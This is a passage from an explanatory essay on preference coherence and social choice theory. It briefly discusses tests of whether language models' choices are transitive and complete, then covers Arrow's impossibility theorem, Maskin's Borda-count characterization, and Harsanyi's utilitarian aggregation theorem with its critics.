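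This is fairly strong evidence that the larger models' answers are close to transitive, and some evidence that they roughly follow expected utility. It is much weaker evidence of completeness, because the models had to pick one of the two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses the same problem in the data developers collect from people. A person who has to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and will look irrational to a system that assumes they had a preference. A language model that cannot compare some options could give the same mixed answers, or it could choose between them consistently and look complete. If it always picks the option listed first, pooling the two orders gives an even split, which looks the same as indifference.

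Thornley's test with the extra dollar would do better. Suppose a model always prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but splits its answers evenly when choosing between the album and either egg option. No set of average scores can produce that pattern, because the even splits would require all three options to have the same score. One commenter on Thornley's post thought such behaviour would be unnatural in an advanced system, which would surely work out which option it valued more. An experimenter could check this by repeating the questions with increasingly large bonuses. If even a small bonus shifts the answers, the model is closer to indifference.

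Such surveys also don't show why the answers are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues' experiment didn't offer the models a series of trades, so its results don't show that the models would avoid a money pump, let alone that avoiding pumps made them coherent. Training may be a likelier cause. Developers often train a language model on a reward that scores each answer with a single number and is learned from people's judgments about which of two answers is better. A model shaped by such a reward could come to rank outcomes on one scale even if it had never had anything to lose through exploitation.

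## Arrow's theorem and the dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Even if every member of a group has complete and transitive preferences, the group as a whole may not. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave an example with three voters:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Two voters out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting on each pair therefore produces what is now called a Condorcet cycle, and whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the group votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

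Condorcet had found a fault in one method. Around 1950 Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, instead listed conditions that an acceptable method might have to meet, and proved that no method meets them all.

### Arrow's conditions

A profile is a list of rankings, one from each person. A social welfare function turns a profile into a collective ranking, and both kinds of ranking may contain ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what has become their usual form:

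- Unrestricted domain: the function gives a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always complete and transitive.
- Pareto condition: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking also orders x and y the same way in both.

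Arrow's theorem is that no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions if there are at least three alternatives and finitely many people. Many lists contain only four because Arrow built social ordering into the definition of a social welfare function. Arrow called the conditions "value judgments", so they are recommendations.

### Why the conditions conflict

One standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too, whatever everyone else prefers. The Pareto condition implies that the group of all people is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

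The first step is to show that a group that wins once, against everyone else, always wins. Suppose that in one profile every member of group G prefers x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the collective ranking puts x above y. Now take a third alternative, z, and a profile in which the members of G rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z, with x and z in any order.

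The earlier result still holds by IIA, so the collective ranking puts x above y. Everyone prefers y to z, so the Pareto condition puts y above z, and by transitivity x is above z. We assumed nothing about how people outside G rank x against z, so by IIA the collective ranking puts x above z whenever everyone in G prefers x to z. The same argument, with the alternatives in different roles, works for every other pair, so G is decisive.

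The second step divides a decisive group into two parts and gives people Condorcet's three rankings:

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | x, y, z |
| Second part of the group | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

The whole decisive group prefers y to z, so the collective ranking puts y above z. If it also puts y above x, the second part has won against everyone else, since nobody outside it prefers y to x, and it is decisive by the first step. Otherwise, x is at least as high as y and therefore above z. Only the first part prefers x to z, so the first part is decisive. Either way we have a smaller decisive group, and we can repeat the argument until one person is left, who is a dictator.

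Unrestricted domain let us give people whatever rankings the argument needed. The number of people has to be finite because an infinite group could keep shrinking without ever being reduced to one person. IIA let us extend a group's victory for x over y in one profile to every profile in which each person ranks the two the same way. Without it, x could lose to y in some of those profiles.

### Giving up one condition at a time

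For each condition, including the minimum of three alternatives, there is a rule that violates it and satisfies the rest.

| Condition given up | Rule that keeps the rest |
|---|---|
| At least three alternatives | Majority rule between two alternatives |
| Unrestricted domain | Majority rule on each pair, for an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences |
| Social ordering | Majority rule on each pair, for all profiles |
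| Pareto condition | All alternatives always tie |
| Non-dictatorship | The collective ranking copies one person's |
| IIA | The Borda count |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains single-peaked preferences with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa likes it hot, Mama likes it cold, and Baby likes it warm but would take hot over cold. Each bear likes the porridge less the further it gets from its favourite temperature in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule gives a transitive ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The middle voter's favourite ranks first, so the bears have warm porridge.

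Relaxing social ordering achieves less than one might hope. Allan Gibbard showed that if only strict collective preferences have to be transitive, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives control to some group of oligarchs. The oligarchs get their way when they agree, and each can veto any strict collective preference opposed to their own. The Pareto condition has had critics too, since Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that, with an unrestricted domain, it conflicts with giving each person the final say over even a small private sphere. But most of the argument has been about IIA.

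### Three reasons to ignore the other alternatives

IIA would prevent spoilers. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, illustrates this with an example based on the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Under plurality rule, where the candidate ranked first by the most voters wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If the middle group moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win with 60%. Nobody would have changed their mind about Kasich and Trump, so the change in their order would violate IIA.

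Arrow himself gave different reasons for IIA, including an example in which a candidate dies after the vote. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But the death changes who is available and leaves preferences unchanged, whereas IIA compares two profiles in which preferences differ. Bengt Hansson argued that Arrow had confused two conditions.

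In 1963 Arrow added that we can observe people's preferences only among alternatives that society could choose. Gerry Mackie replied that this justifies ignoring what voters in the American election of 2000 thought of Abraham Lincoln, but not what they thought of Ralph Nader. Nader was on the ballot, yet IIA still excludes preferences about him from the comparison of Bush with Gore. The word "irrelevant" makes it easy to confuse alternatives that society can't choose with available ones outside the pair being compared.

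A better argument of this kind is that people may not report their preferences honestly. In a Borda count with four candidates, each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter dishonestly ranks B last, B drops to 9 points and A wins. Borda is said to have answered that his method was meant for honest people. This is a serious practical objection, but it concerns how people will vote, not which collective ranking would be right if we knew their preferences.

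The third reason is that strength of preference should not count. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Rankings don't let people state how strongly they feel, and IIA also rules out inferring it from where they rank the other alternatives. Someone who thinks strength of preference matters can accept the argument about spoilers and reject this one, so we need to ask whether a weaker condition would prevent spoilers.

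### What rankings leave out

Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, traces the problem to an earlier decision to admit only rankings. Utilitarian economists had compared one person's gains with another's losses. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that such comparisons had no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Economists then tried to judge a society's welfare from the kind of information found on ballots.

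An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much this leaves out. Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor, and we could take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul prefers the transfer and Peter prefers things as they are. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, each would have the same preference as before about a transfer from Peter to Paul, but most people would judge it very differently.

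IIA alone would allow a social welfare function to approve the first transfer and reject the second, because they involve different pairs of alternatives. The first step of the proof shows that Arrow's other conditions, combined with IIA, rule this out. If Peter and Paul are the only people, approving the transfer to poor Paul means that Paul's preference has prevailed over everyone else's, so it must also prevail when he is rich. The function therefore cannot side with whoever is poorer.

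IIA even excludes some ethical information that rankings contain. In Marc Fleurbaey's example, Ann and Bob each have a basket of apples and oranges. To find out whether Ann envies Bob, we need to know how she ranks the present distribution against one in which they have swapped baskets. When we compare the present distribution with some other one, the swapped distribution is a third alternative, so a social welfare function that satisfies IIA cannot use Ann's ranking of it.

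Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds if people report utilities on a numerical scale rather than only rank the options, unless we can also compare different people's scales. If we can, we could, for example, maximize total utility or give priority to the worst off. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even when we can compare both levels and differences of utility, the feasible rules must still ignore a range of distributional issues.

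Grading candidates is another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If voters call each candidate "good", "acceptable" or "poor", we can rank candidates by their median grade, and this satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Nobody's grade for Nader affects whether Gore's median is higher than Bush's. But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If people may have very different standards for "good", grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem much like Arrow's applies. Late in life, Arrow accepted that grading "changes the nature of voting".

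### Maskin's weaker condition

Eric Maskin keeps the rankings and weakens IIA. In this example, 45 voters out of 100 rank x first, z second and y third, and the other 55 rank y first, x second and z third. A Borda count with three, two and one points gives:

| | Points from the 45 | Points from the 55 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 135 | 110 | 245 |
| y | 45 | 165 | 210 |
| z | 90 | 55 | 145 |

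Suppose the 45 voters move z to the bottom, so that they rank x first and y second. Then x still has 245 points, but y has 255 and wins. No voter has changed how they rank x against y, so the Borda count violates IIA.

Maskin thinks the reversal is reasonable. When the 45 voters put z between x and y, their ranking suggests that they see a large difference between x and y. When they put z below both, the difference may be smaller. The argument about spoilers does not apply, because z took no first places from the other alternatives. The proposed replacement, modified IIA, requires the collective order of x and y to stay the same across two profiles only if each person ranks x against y the same way in both and puts the same number of alternatives between them.

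Modified IIA still rules out plurality rule's mistake in the Republican example. The middle group can rank Rubio first or last without putting him between Kasich and Trump, so the collective order of Kasich and Trump must stay the same. Voting with a runoff between the top two also violates the condition. If the groups of 25% and 35% swap sizes, Kasich comes third and is eliminated, and Trump beats Rubio in the runoff. Kasich would have won outright if Rubio's supporters had ranked Rubio last.

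To support the inference about strength of preference, Maskin imagines a spectator who does not know a voter's utilities and has no reason to treat the three alternatives differently. The spectator's probabilities are therefore exchangeable, meaning that swapping the alternatives' names does not change them. For example, the voter's utilities might be 10, 7 and 0, without the spectator knowing which alternative has which utility. If z is between x and y, the difference between x and y is 10. If z is below both, the difference is 3, and if z is above both, it is 7. A voter who ranks z between x and y therefore has, on average, a stronger preference between them than one who ranks z first or last.

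This assumption determines more than the direction of the inference. With three alternatives, the two smaller differences add up to the large one, and exchangeability makes them equally likely, so their average is exactly half the large difference. This matches the Borda count, which treats a gap of two places as worth twice a gap of one, though the match is no longer exact with four or more alternatives. So anyone who accepts exchangeability, wants to add up utilities, and is willing to treat every voter's scale alike is already close to the Borda count before seeing any axioms.

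### How the Borda count follows

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only social welfare function that satisfies a set of seven conditions. Three of them extend the conditions in May's theorem on majority rule to more than two alternatives. The proof assumes that no individual ranking contains a tie and that the voters form a continuum, so that a group can be any fraction of the electorate.

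| Condition | What it requires | Rule that violates only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | A collective ranking for every profile | Majority rule on each pair, which fails when there is a cycle |
| Modified IIA | As above | Runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Exchanging rankings among voters changes nothing | A Borda count in which some voters have more weight |
| Neutrality | Renaming the alternatives renames them in the result | A Borda count with bonus points for one alternative |
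| Positive responsiveness | If x rises against y on some ballots, x does not fall against y in the result, and a tie between them becomes a win for x | All alternatives always tie |
| Ranking consistency | If several separate groups each arrive at the same collective ranking, without ties, its top alternative is also top for all of them together | Borda points with weights that depend on how other people vote |
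| Continuity | If x is at least as high as y in a series of profiles that approach a limit, the same is true at the limit | The Borda count, except that it breaks one particular kind of tie |

The Pareto condition and non-dictatorship follow from these seven, so Maskin does not need to assume them.

A special case shows where the points come from. Suppose that people may submit only Condorcet's three rankings, and that a third of them choose each:

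- x, y, z
- y, z, x
- z, x, y

Then x and y must tie. If x were above y, we could rename x as y, y as z and z as x, and by neutrality y would be above z. Renaming again would put z above x. Each renaming still leaves a third of the voters with each ranking, so by anonymity all three results hold for the same profile, and they form a cycle.

The first and third rankings both put x directly above y. By modified IIA, voters can move between those two rankings without affecting the tie, as long as exactly a third of all voters choose the second. By positive responsiveness, x wins if fewer than a third choose the second ranking, and y wins if more do. The Borda count gives the same results, because a ballot with the second ranking gives y two points more than x, and a ballot with either of the others gives x one point more than y. For other profiles, the proof breaks every Borda tie into symmetrical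 cases like this one, then combines them using ranking consistency and continuity.

None of the conditions mentions comparisons between people, as Maskin points out, but the result implies one. One voter who puts x two places above y exactly cancels two voters who put y one place above x. A voter whose livelihood depends on the outcome has no more influence than one with the same ranking who hardly cares. Robbins would still object to treating their preferences as equally strong, and a utilitarian would object that their preferences are not equally strong.

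Sen describes this kind of theorem as brinkmanship. Each new axiom excludes more rules, and the theorist has to stop when just one is left. If we replace modified IIA in Maskin's list with Arrow's original condition, no rule is left.

### What Maskin's conditions bring in

Whether modified IIA prevents spoilers depends on what counts as a spoiler. Maskin counts a candidate as a spoiler only if some voters, by ranking that candidate first, change which of two others wins. In the example with 45 and 55 voters, nobody ranks z first, so z is not a spoiler by this definition. But everyone ranks z immediately below x, as they might if z were a slightly less appealing candidate from the same party. If only x and y stand, y wins by 55 votes to 45, but if z also stands, x wins. The majority who ranked y first would surely say that z had spoiled the election.

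Exchangeability does not fit this case either. If we know that z is almost the same as x, then a voter who ranks z between x and y tells us very little about how strongly they prefer x to y. Maskin answers that societies choose a voting rule long before they know who the candidates will be, and at that stage the alternatives are interchangeable. This supports the inference on average over many elections. But parties choose their candidates after they know the rule, and the Borda count gives them a reason to nominate nearly identical candidates.

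The example also shows that we can't always respect both majorities and strength of preference. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan judge a rule by how much we should expect it to erode whichever of the two principles it violates. On this measure, majority rule does better than the Borda count, and plurality rule does better than majority rule. The second finding is a reason for caution, since the measure gives no separate weight to spoilers, the main complaint against plurality rule.

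Modified IIA also became more demanding as the work developed. *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (Maskin 2020) lets the social ranking of x and y depend on which alternatives voters place between them, whereas the later version lets it depend only on how many. The two versions are equivalent when there are three alternatives. With more, the later version doesn't let a rule distinguish between a voter who puts a serious rival between x and y and one who puts a joke candidate there.

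Ranking consistency looks like the mildest condition on the list, since as far as Maskin knows every standard voting method in use satisfies it. The theorem fails without it, however, as Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows by constructing other rules for three candidates. One of Gendler's rules divides the six possible rankings into two families. The first contains the three in the list above, and the second contains the other three. The rule multiplies the points on each ballot by 6 plus the fraction of voters whose ballots are in the same family. With 100 voters, it can give a different winner from the Borda count:

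| Voters | Ranking | Family | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | x, z, y | Second | 6.7 |
| 30 | y, x, z | Second | 6.7 |
| 27 | y, z, x | First | 6.3 |
| 3 | x, y, z | First | 6.3 |

The Borda count gives y 217 points and x 216, so y wins. With the weights, x has 1,432.8 points and y 1,419.1, so x wins. The weighted rule satisfies modified IIA because the gap between x and y on a ballot alone shows which family the ballot belongs to. The rule also treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and satisfies the Pareto condition and positive responsiveness.

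Few people would want to use this rule, and Gendler calls the way it combines the two families "pathological". But its existence proves that modified IIA and May's conditions do not by themselves imply the Borda count. We also need a premise about how the votes of separate groups combine. Peyton Young showed in 1975 that a stronger form of consistency, together with unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality, already implies that the rule awards a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot.

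In *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, Maskin (2022) acknowledges that an earlier version of the proof used ranking consistency without stating it, and credits Gendler with an example that shows the condition is necessary. Some readers of Cox's theorem also left out an assumption, but unlike them, Maskin added the missing condition to the list, where others can now dispute it.

The characterization also assumes a continuum of voters, whereas real electorates are finite. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this setting because it requires a finite number of people, although anonymity still excludes any rule that would satisfy Arrow's conditions in an infinite society. A finite electorate does not make the characterization easier, because Gendler's rules have finite versions if there are enough voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition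 in finite societies*, extend the characterization to finitely many voters by replacing continuity with an axiom that a small change in voters' preferences should not affect the result too much. This removes the need for an infinite electorate but does not answer the objections about near copies and strategic voting.

### Whether democracy is impossible

Maskin has presented this work under the title *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024). It resolves the conflict for people who accept modified IIA in place of the original, but the theorem still stands. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that the theorem makes democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, an incoherent illusion.

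This conclusion depends on several further premises, including that the will of the people must be a complete and transitive ranking of all the alternatives. But an election needs only a winner, and a people might have a clear will on some questions and none on others. Dropping this premise does not by itself remove the difficulty, because Sen proved a very similar impossibility without requiring collective choices to be consistent with each other.

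Another premise is that the people's will must satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and depend only on rankings. This is hard to defend as part of what "the will of the people" means. Someone who asks what a town wants would normally care how strongly its residents feel, and would be willing to hear what they think of a third option.

Riker's conclusion also depends on how often the troublesome profiles occur. Arrow's theorem implies that every rule fails for some possible profile, but a rule need not fail in most elections. If people disagree mainly along one dimension, such as left to right, majority rule may work well. Christian List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern. Majority rule can still produce cycles for other profiles, but the evidence is relevant to whether a particular society should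 worry about them.

The popular summary that only a dictatorship can make consistent decisions has a similar problem. An Arrovian dictator is someone whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, which need not involve any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that votes by majority, one of whom, Zelig, always adopts the opinions of whoever is sitting closest. Zelig is always on the winning side and so is formally a dictator, but only follows the others. This can happen only because Zelig's copying limits the committee's possible preference profiles. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator would prevail even against everyone else, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning. That is a reason to reject dictatorship, but we do not have to choose between it and chaos, because we could use the Borda count, grades, or majority rule with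 a way of breaking cycles.

Finally, the argument assumes that democracy consists in carrying out a collective will. But a country could satisfy every understanding of democracy that Gallie described, such as equal access to political office, even if no ranking of policies deserved to be called the will of its people.

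## Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism

Arrow rejected adding up people's utilities, but in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a society must add them up if it handles risk rationally and respects its members' unanimous judgments. Harsanyi saw this as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. Earlier utilitarians had said little to justify adding. Jeremy Bentham told readers to "sum up" an act's good and bad tendencies for each person, but he never argued that summing was the right way to combine them (Greaves, 2017, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*).

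### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms.
- Society's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Choose any utility functions v₁, …, vₙ that represent the individuals' preferences by expected utility, and any v that represents society's in the same way. The theorem is that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

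v = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ + b.

These conditions alone allow a weight to be zero or negative. The weights can all be positive if society also prefers one lottery to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile of preferences. It does not require society to keep the same weights when people's preferences change.

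### Two people and some fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show with a few lotteries why the result is a sum. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each gives a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose that Ann gives an apple 0.5 and Bob gives a strawberry 0.8. Society gives 1 to the outcome in which both get bananas and 0 to the one in which both get coconuts. Now compare two lotteries that depend on a fair coin:

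| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
| Lottery 2 | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both, so each is indifferent between the lotteries. By Pareto indifference, society is also indifferent, so the lotteries have the same expected social utility. Since giving both people coconuts has zero social utility, the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry equals that of giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut plus that of giving Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

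Next, suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, so society is too. If a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has a social utility of 0.4, then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob must have a social utility of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Similarly, if a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann has a social utility of 0.6, then a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann must have a social utility of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob together have a social utility of 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68, which is 0.4 times Ann's utility plus 0.6 times Bob's.

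The proof relies on the structural assumption that any result for Ann can occur together with any result for Bob. The assumption fails when, for example, a street lamp lights both their houses or neither. Michael Resnik noticed in 1983 that Harsanyi had used the assumption without stating it, and Harsanyi made it explicit in 1992. Unlike the gap in Cox's theorem, this one does little harm, because the weighted sum follows even without the assumption, though the weights may then not be unique.

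### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but called the result "primarily a representation theorem". The utilities in it are numbers that represent how people rank lotteries. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, and the axioms don't imply that these numbers measure it.

Suppose we can measure Ann's and Bob's well-being independently of their attitudes to risk, and that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Suppose also that society gives them equal weight.

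| | Well-being | Total well-being | Utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome | 25 and 25 | 50 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| Unequal outcome | 64 and 0 | 64 | 8 and 0 | 8 |

A society that adds utilities satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions and prefers the equal outcome, but a utilitarian prefers the unequal one. This society is prioritarian: it gives more weight to benefits the worse off the recipient is. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore compatible with prioritarianism, the best-known rival to utilitarianism.

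John Weymark also pointed out, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), that the linear formula depends on a decision to represent preferences by expected utility, which is convenient but which the axioms do not require. Ann ranks lotteries by their expected utility, but squaring the expected utilities keeps the lotteries in the same order, as long as no utility is negative. If we represent both people's preferences by these squares, the formula for the same social ranking adds the square roots of the new numbers and is no longer linear.

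Broome agrees that it is "perhaps, an overstatement" to say that the theorem supports utilitarianism, but he values it for linking attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. In the example, Ann's utility is the square root of her well-being, so she prefers 25 units of well-being for certain (a utility of 5) to an even chance of 64 or nothing (an expected utility of 4). The same square root makes society prefer 25 for each person to 64 for one and nothing for the other.

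The theorem also does not determine the weights. If we double every number on Ann's scale and halve Ann's weight, society's ranking stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we can compare Ann's scale with Bob's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) finds the same limit in a later version of the theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle presupposes that we can compare people's levels of well-being.

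Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining a rational observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post, quotes his claim that averaging everyone's utilities then follows "without any additional ethical postulates". But assuming an equal chance is itself an ethical postulate, though an attractive one.

### Three attempts to connect utility with welfare

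Harsanyi did not understand what Sen was asking for. He replied that if we must rank policies by adding up these utilities anyway, refusing to call them welfare is a "camouflage operation". This reply does not answer someone who thinks well-being is a different quantity, so later defenders of the theorem have each added a premise.

John Broome appeals to Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. If this is true, utility is a linear function of well-being, and the square-root example cannot arise. The hypothesis is hard to believe if we can measure well-being independently, because it implies that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is just as good as keeping what you have. We can often tell which of two lives is better, but Broome doubts that we have a clear idea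 of how much better, so he proposes using the hypothesis to define amounts of well-being from our judgments about risk. The amounts in the table would then be 0, 5 and 8, and the figures 25 and 64 would mean nothing.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several other ways to define amounts of well-being. Health economists, for example, sometimes ask how many years in a poor state would be as good as one year in a good state, which assumes that well-being adds up over a lifetime. They also ask how many people must get a small benefit to balance a large benefit to one person. The second method assumes that well-being adds up across people, so using it to defend utilitarianism would be circular.

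In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse that appeals to measurement theory. He concedes that they identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept their proposal as a defence of Harsanyi's ethical conclusion.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" was indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi made the word more exact without changing the subject, much as Carnap recommended for inexact concepts generally. Similarly, we can't say whether a cubic parcel that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until we decide whether "twice as big" refers to the parcel's side, the area of its face or its volume.

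Greaves needs the premise that earlier usage left the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale open as one possible meaning of "well-being". Greaves tentatively argues that a scale based on which risks are good for a person must reflect how much the difference between two outcomes matters, whereas a count of brain states might not. If Bentham's words already referred to a definite amount of pleasure, Sen's objection stands. But even if Greaves is right, the society in the table prefers the same outcome whether we describe it as utilitarian about 5s and 8s or as prioritarian about 25s and 64s.

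Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start from Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent concept of utility. They introduce an observer who ranks sure outcomes by adding up independently given amounts of well-being. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the observer also ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. Given some technical conditions, including that people's interests differ enough, the two sums can produce the same ranking only if each person's well-being is a linear function of their utility. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

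The square-root example shows what the premise excludes. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between 16 units for certain and an even chance of 64 or nothing. Both are therefore indifferent between each getting 16 and tossing a coin to decide which of them gets 64. But the observer counts a total of 32 in the first case and 64 in the second, however the coin lands, and so prefers the coin toss, which violates Pareto indifference.

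Fleurbaey and Mongin say that their argument does not beg the question, because no single assumption implies that utility measures well-being, and that they know of no utilitarian who would call the premise irrelevant to the doctrine. But a utilitarian could coherently reject the premise by holding, like the observer in the example, that total well-being is what counts even if everyone would prefer to play safe. Greaves makes the opposite objection, that if "well-being" was indeterminate, the independent amounts have no definite meaning. The defenders cannot all be right, since Fleurbaey and Mongin need the independent measure that Greaves denies we had.

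### A fair chance

All three replies accept Harsanyi's axioms. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to one of them, the requirement that society's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal 1992) describes his example, in which two identical people could use an indivisible good. Suppose the good is a kidney that gives a utility of 1 to whoever gets it, and society is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob.

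| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it outright | Ann | Ann |
| Toss a coin | Ann | Bob |

Under heads, the two policies have the same result. Under tails, they differ only in who gets the kidney, and society is indifferent about that. Independence therefore requires society to be indifferent between the policies, and the sum of utilities is 1 in every case. But many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a chance. Like the certainty of $2,400 in the Allais choices, this advantage does not show up when we compare the options one column at a time.

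Courts have taken this advantage seriously. In 1841 a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

Harsanyi called the expected utility axioms "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions." He replied to Diamond that if fairness requires a coin toss before Ann gets the kidney, it should require another once she has won, and so on without end. He also argued that a "great biological lottery" has already given people different genes and circumstances, so an official lottery adds nothing. We would not think it fairer to shuffle everyone's genes again.

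Epstein and Segal reply that Ann and Bob have equal claims before the toss but not after Ann has won it. Society can therefore stop after one toss if it counts the chance Bob has already had. They also recommend a lottery only when giving the item to one person would be just as good as giving it to the other, and that may no longer be true if nature has already given both a chance.

They support this with a theorem that keeps Harsanyi's other assumptions, with the stronger Pareto condition, but replaces social independence with two conditions. Both apply when society is indifferent between two lotteries. The first requires that choosing one lottery with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3 be as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other probability. The second requires that if someone prefers one lottery and someone else prefers the other, an even chance of each be better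 than either. Social utility then has to be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, such as the product of Ann's and Bob's. With that product, giving Ann the kidney scores 1 × 0 = 0, a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 scores 2/9, and a fair toss scores 1/4.

Alternatively, we can keep independence and describe the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it without one" are then different outcomes, and the second is worse. Broome defends this distinction independently of the axiom, arguing that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, we can at least give them equal chances.

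How this affects Harsanyi's theorem depends on whether unfairness is bad for Bob. If it lowers his utility by 0.2, giving Ann the kidney outright yields a total utility of 0.8 and the toss yields 1, so adding utilities favours the toss. But if unfairness is bad without being worse for anyone, society will sometimes prefer one outcome to another when everyone is indifferent between them, which violates Pareto indifference.

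Other critics reject Pareto indifference because they care about equality in the final result. In the fruit example, Lottery 1 always gives Ann and Bob similar outcomes, while Lottery 2 always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. These critics will prefer Lottery 1, even though Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two.

The Pareto conditions are also less convincing when people disagree about probabilities. Two people may both want to bet their savings against each other because each is sure of winning, but their agreement is a poor reason for society to approve. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise that the theorem does not extend well to Savage's framework, where people's probabilities can differ. Small departures from the Pareto conditions matter less. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that they still leave society's utility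 close to a weighted sum of individual utilities.

### Against whom it begs the question

Harsanyi states his three assumptions without mentioning addition. Someone undecided about utilitarianism can accept them on the grounds that governments should handle risk consistently and should not overrule a preference everyone shares. For this person, the theorem does not beg the question, and it is informative because few people would guess that these two ideas lead to a weighted sum of individual utilities.

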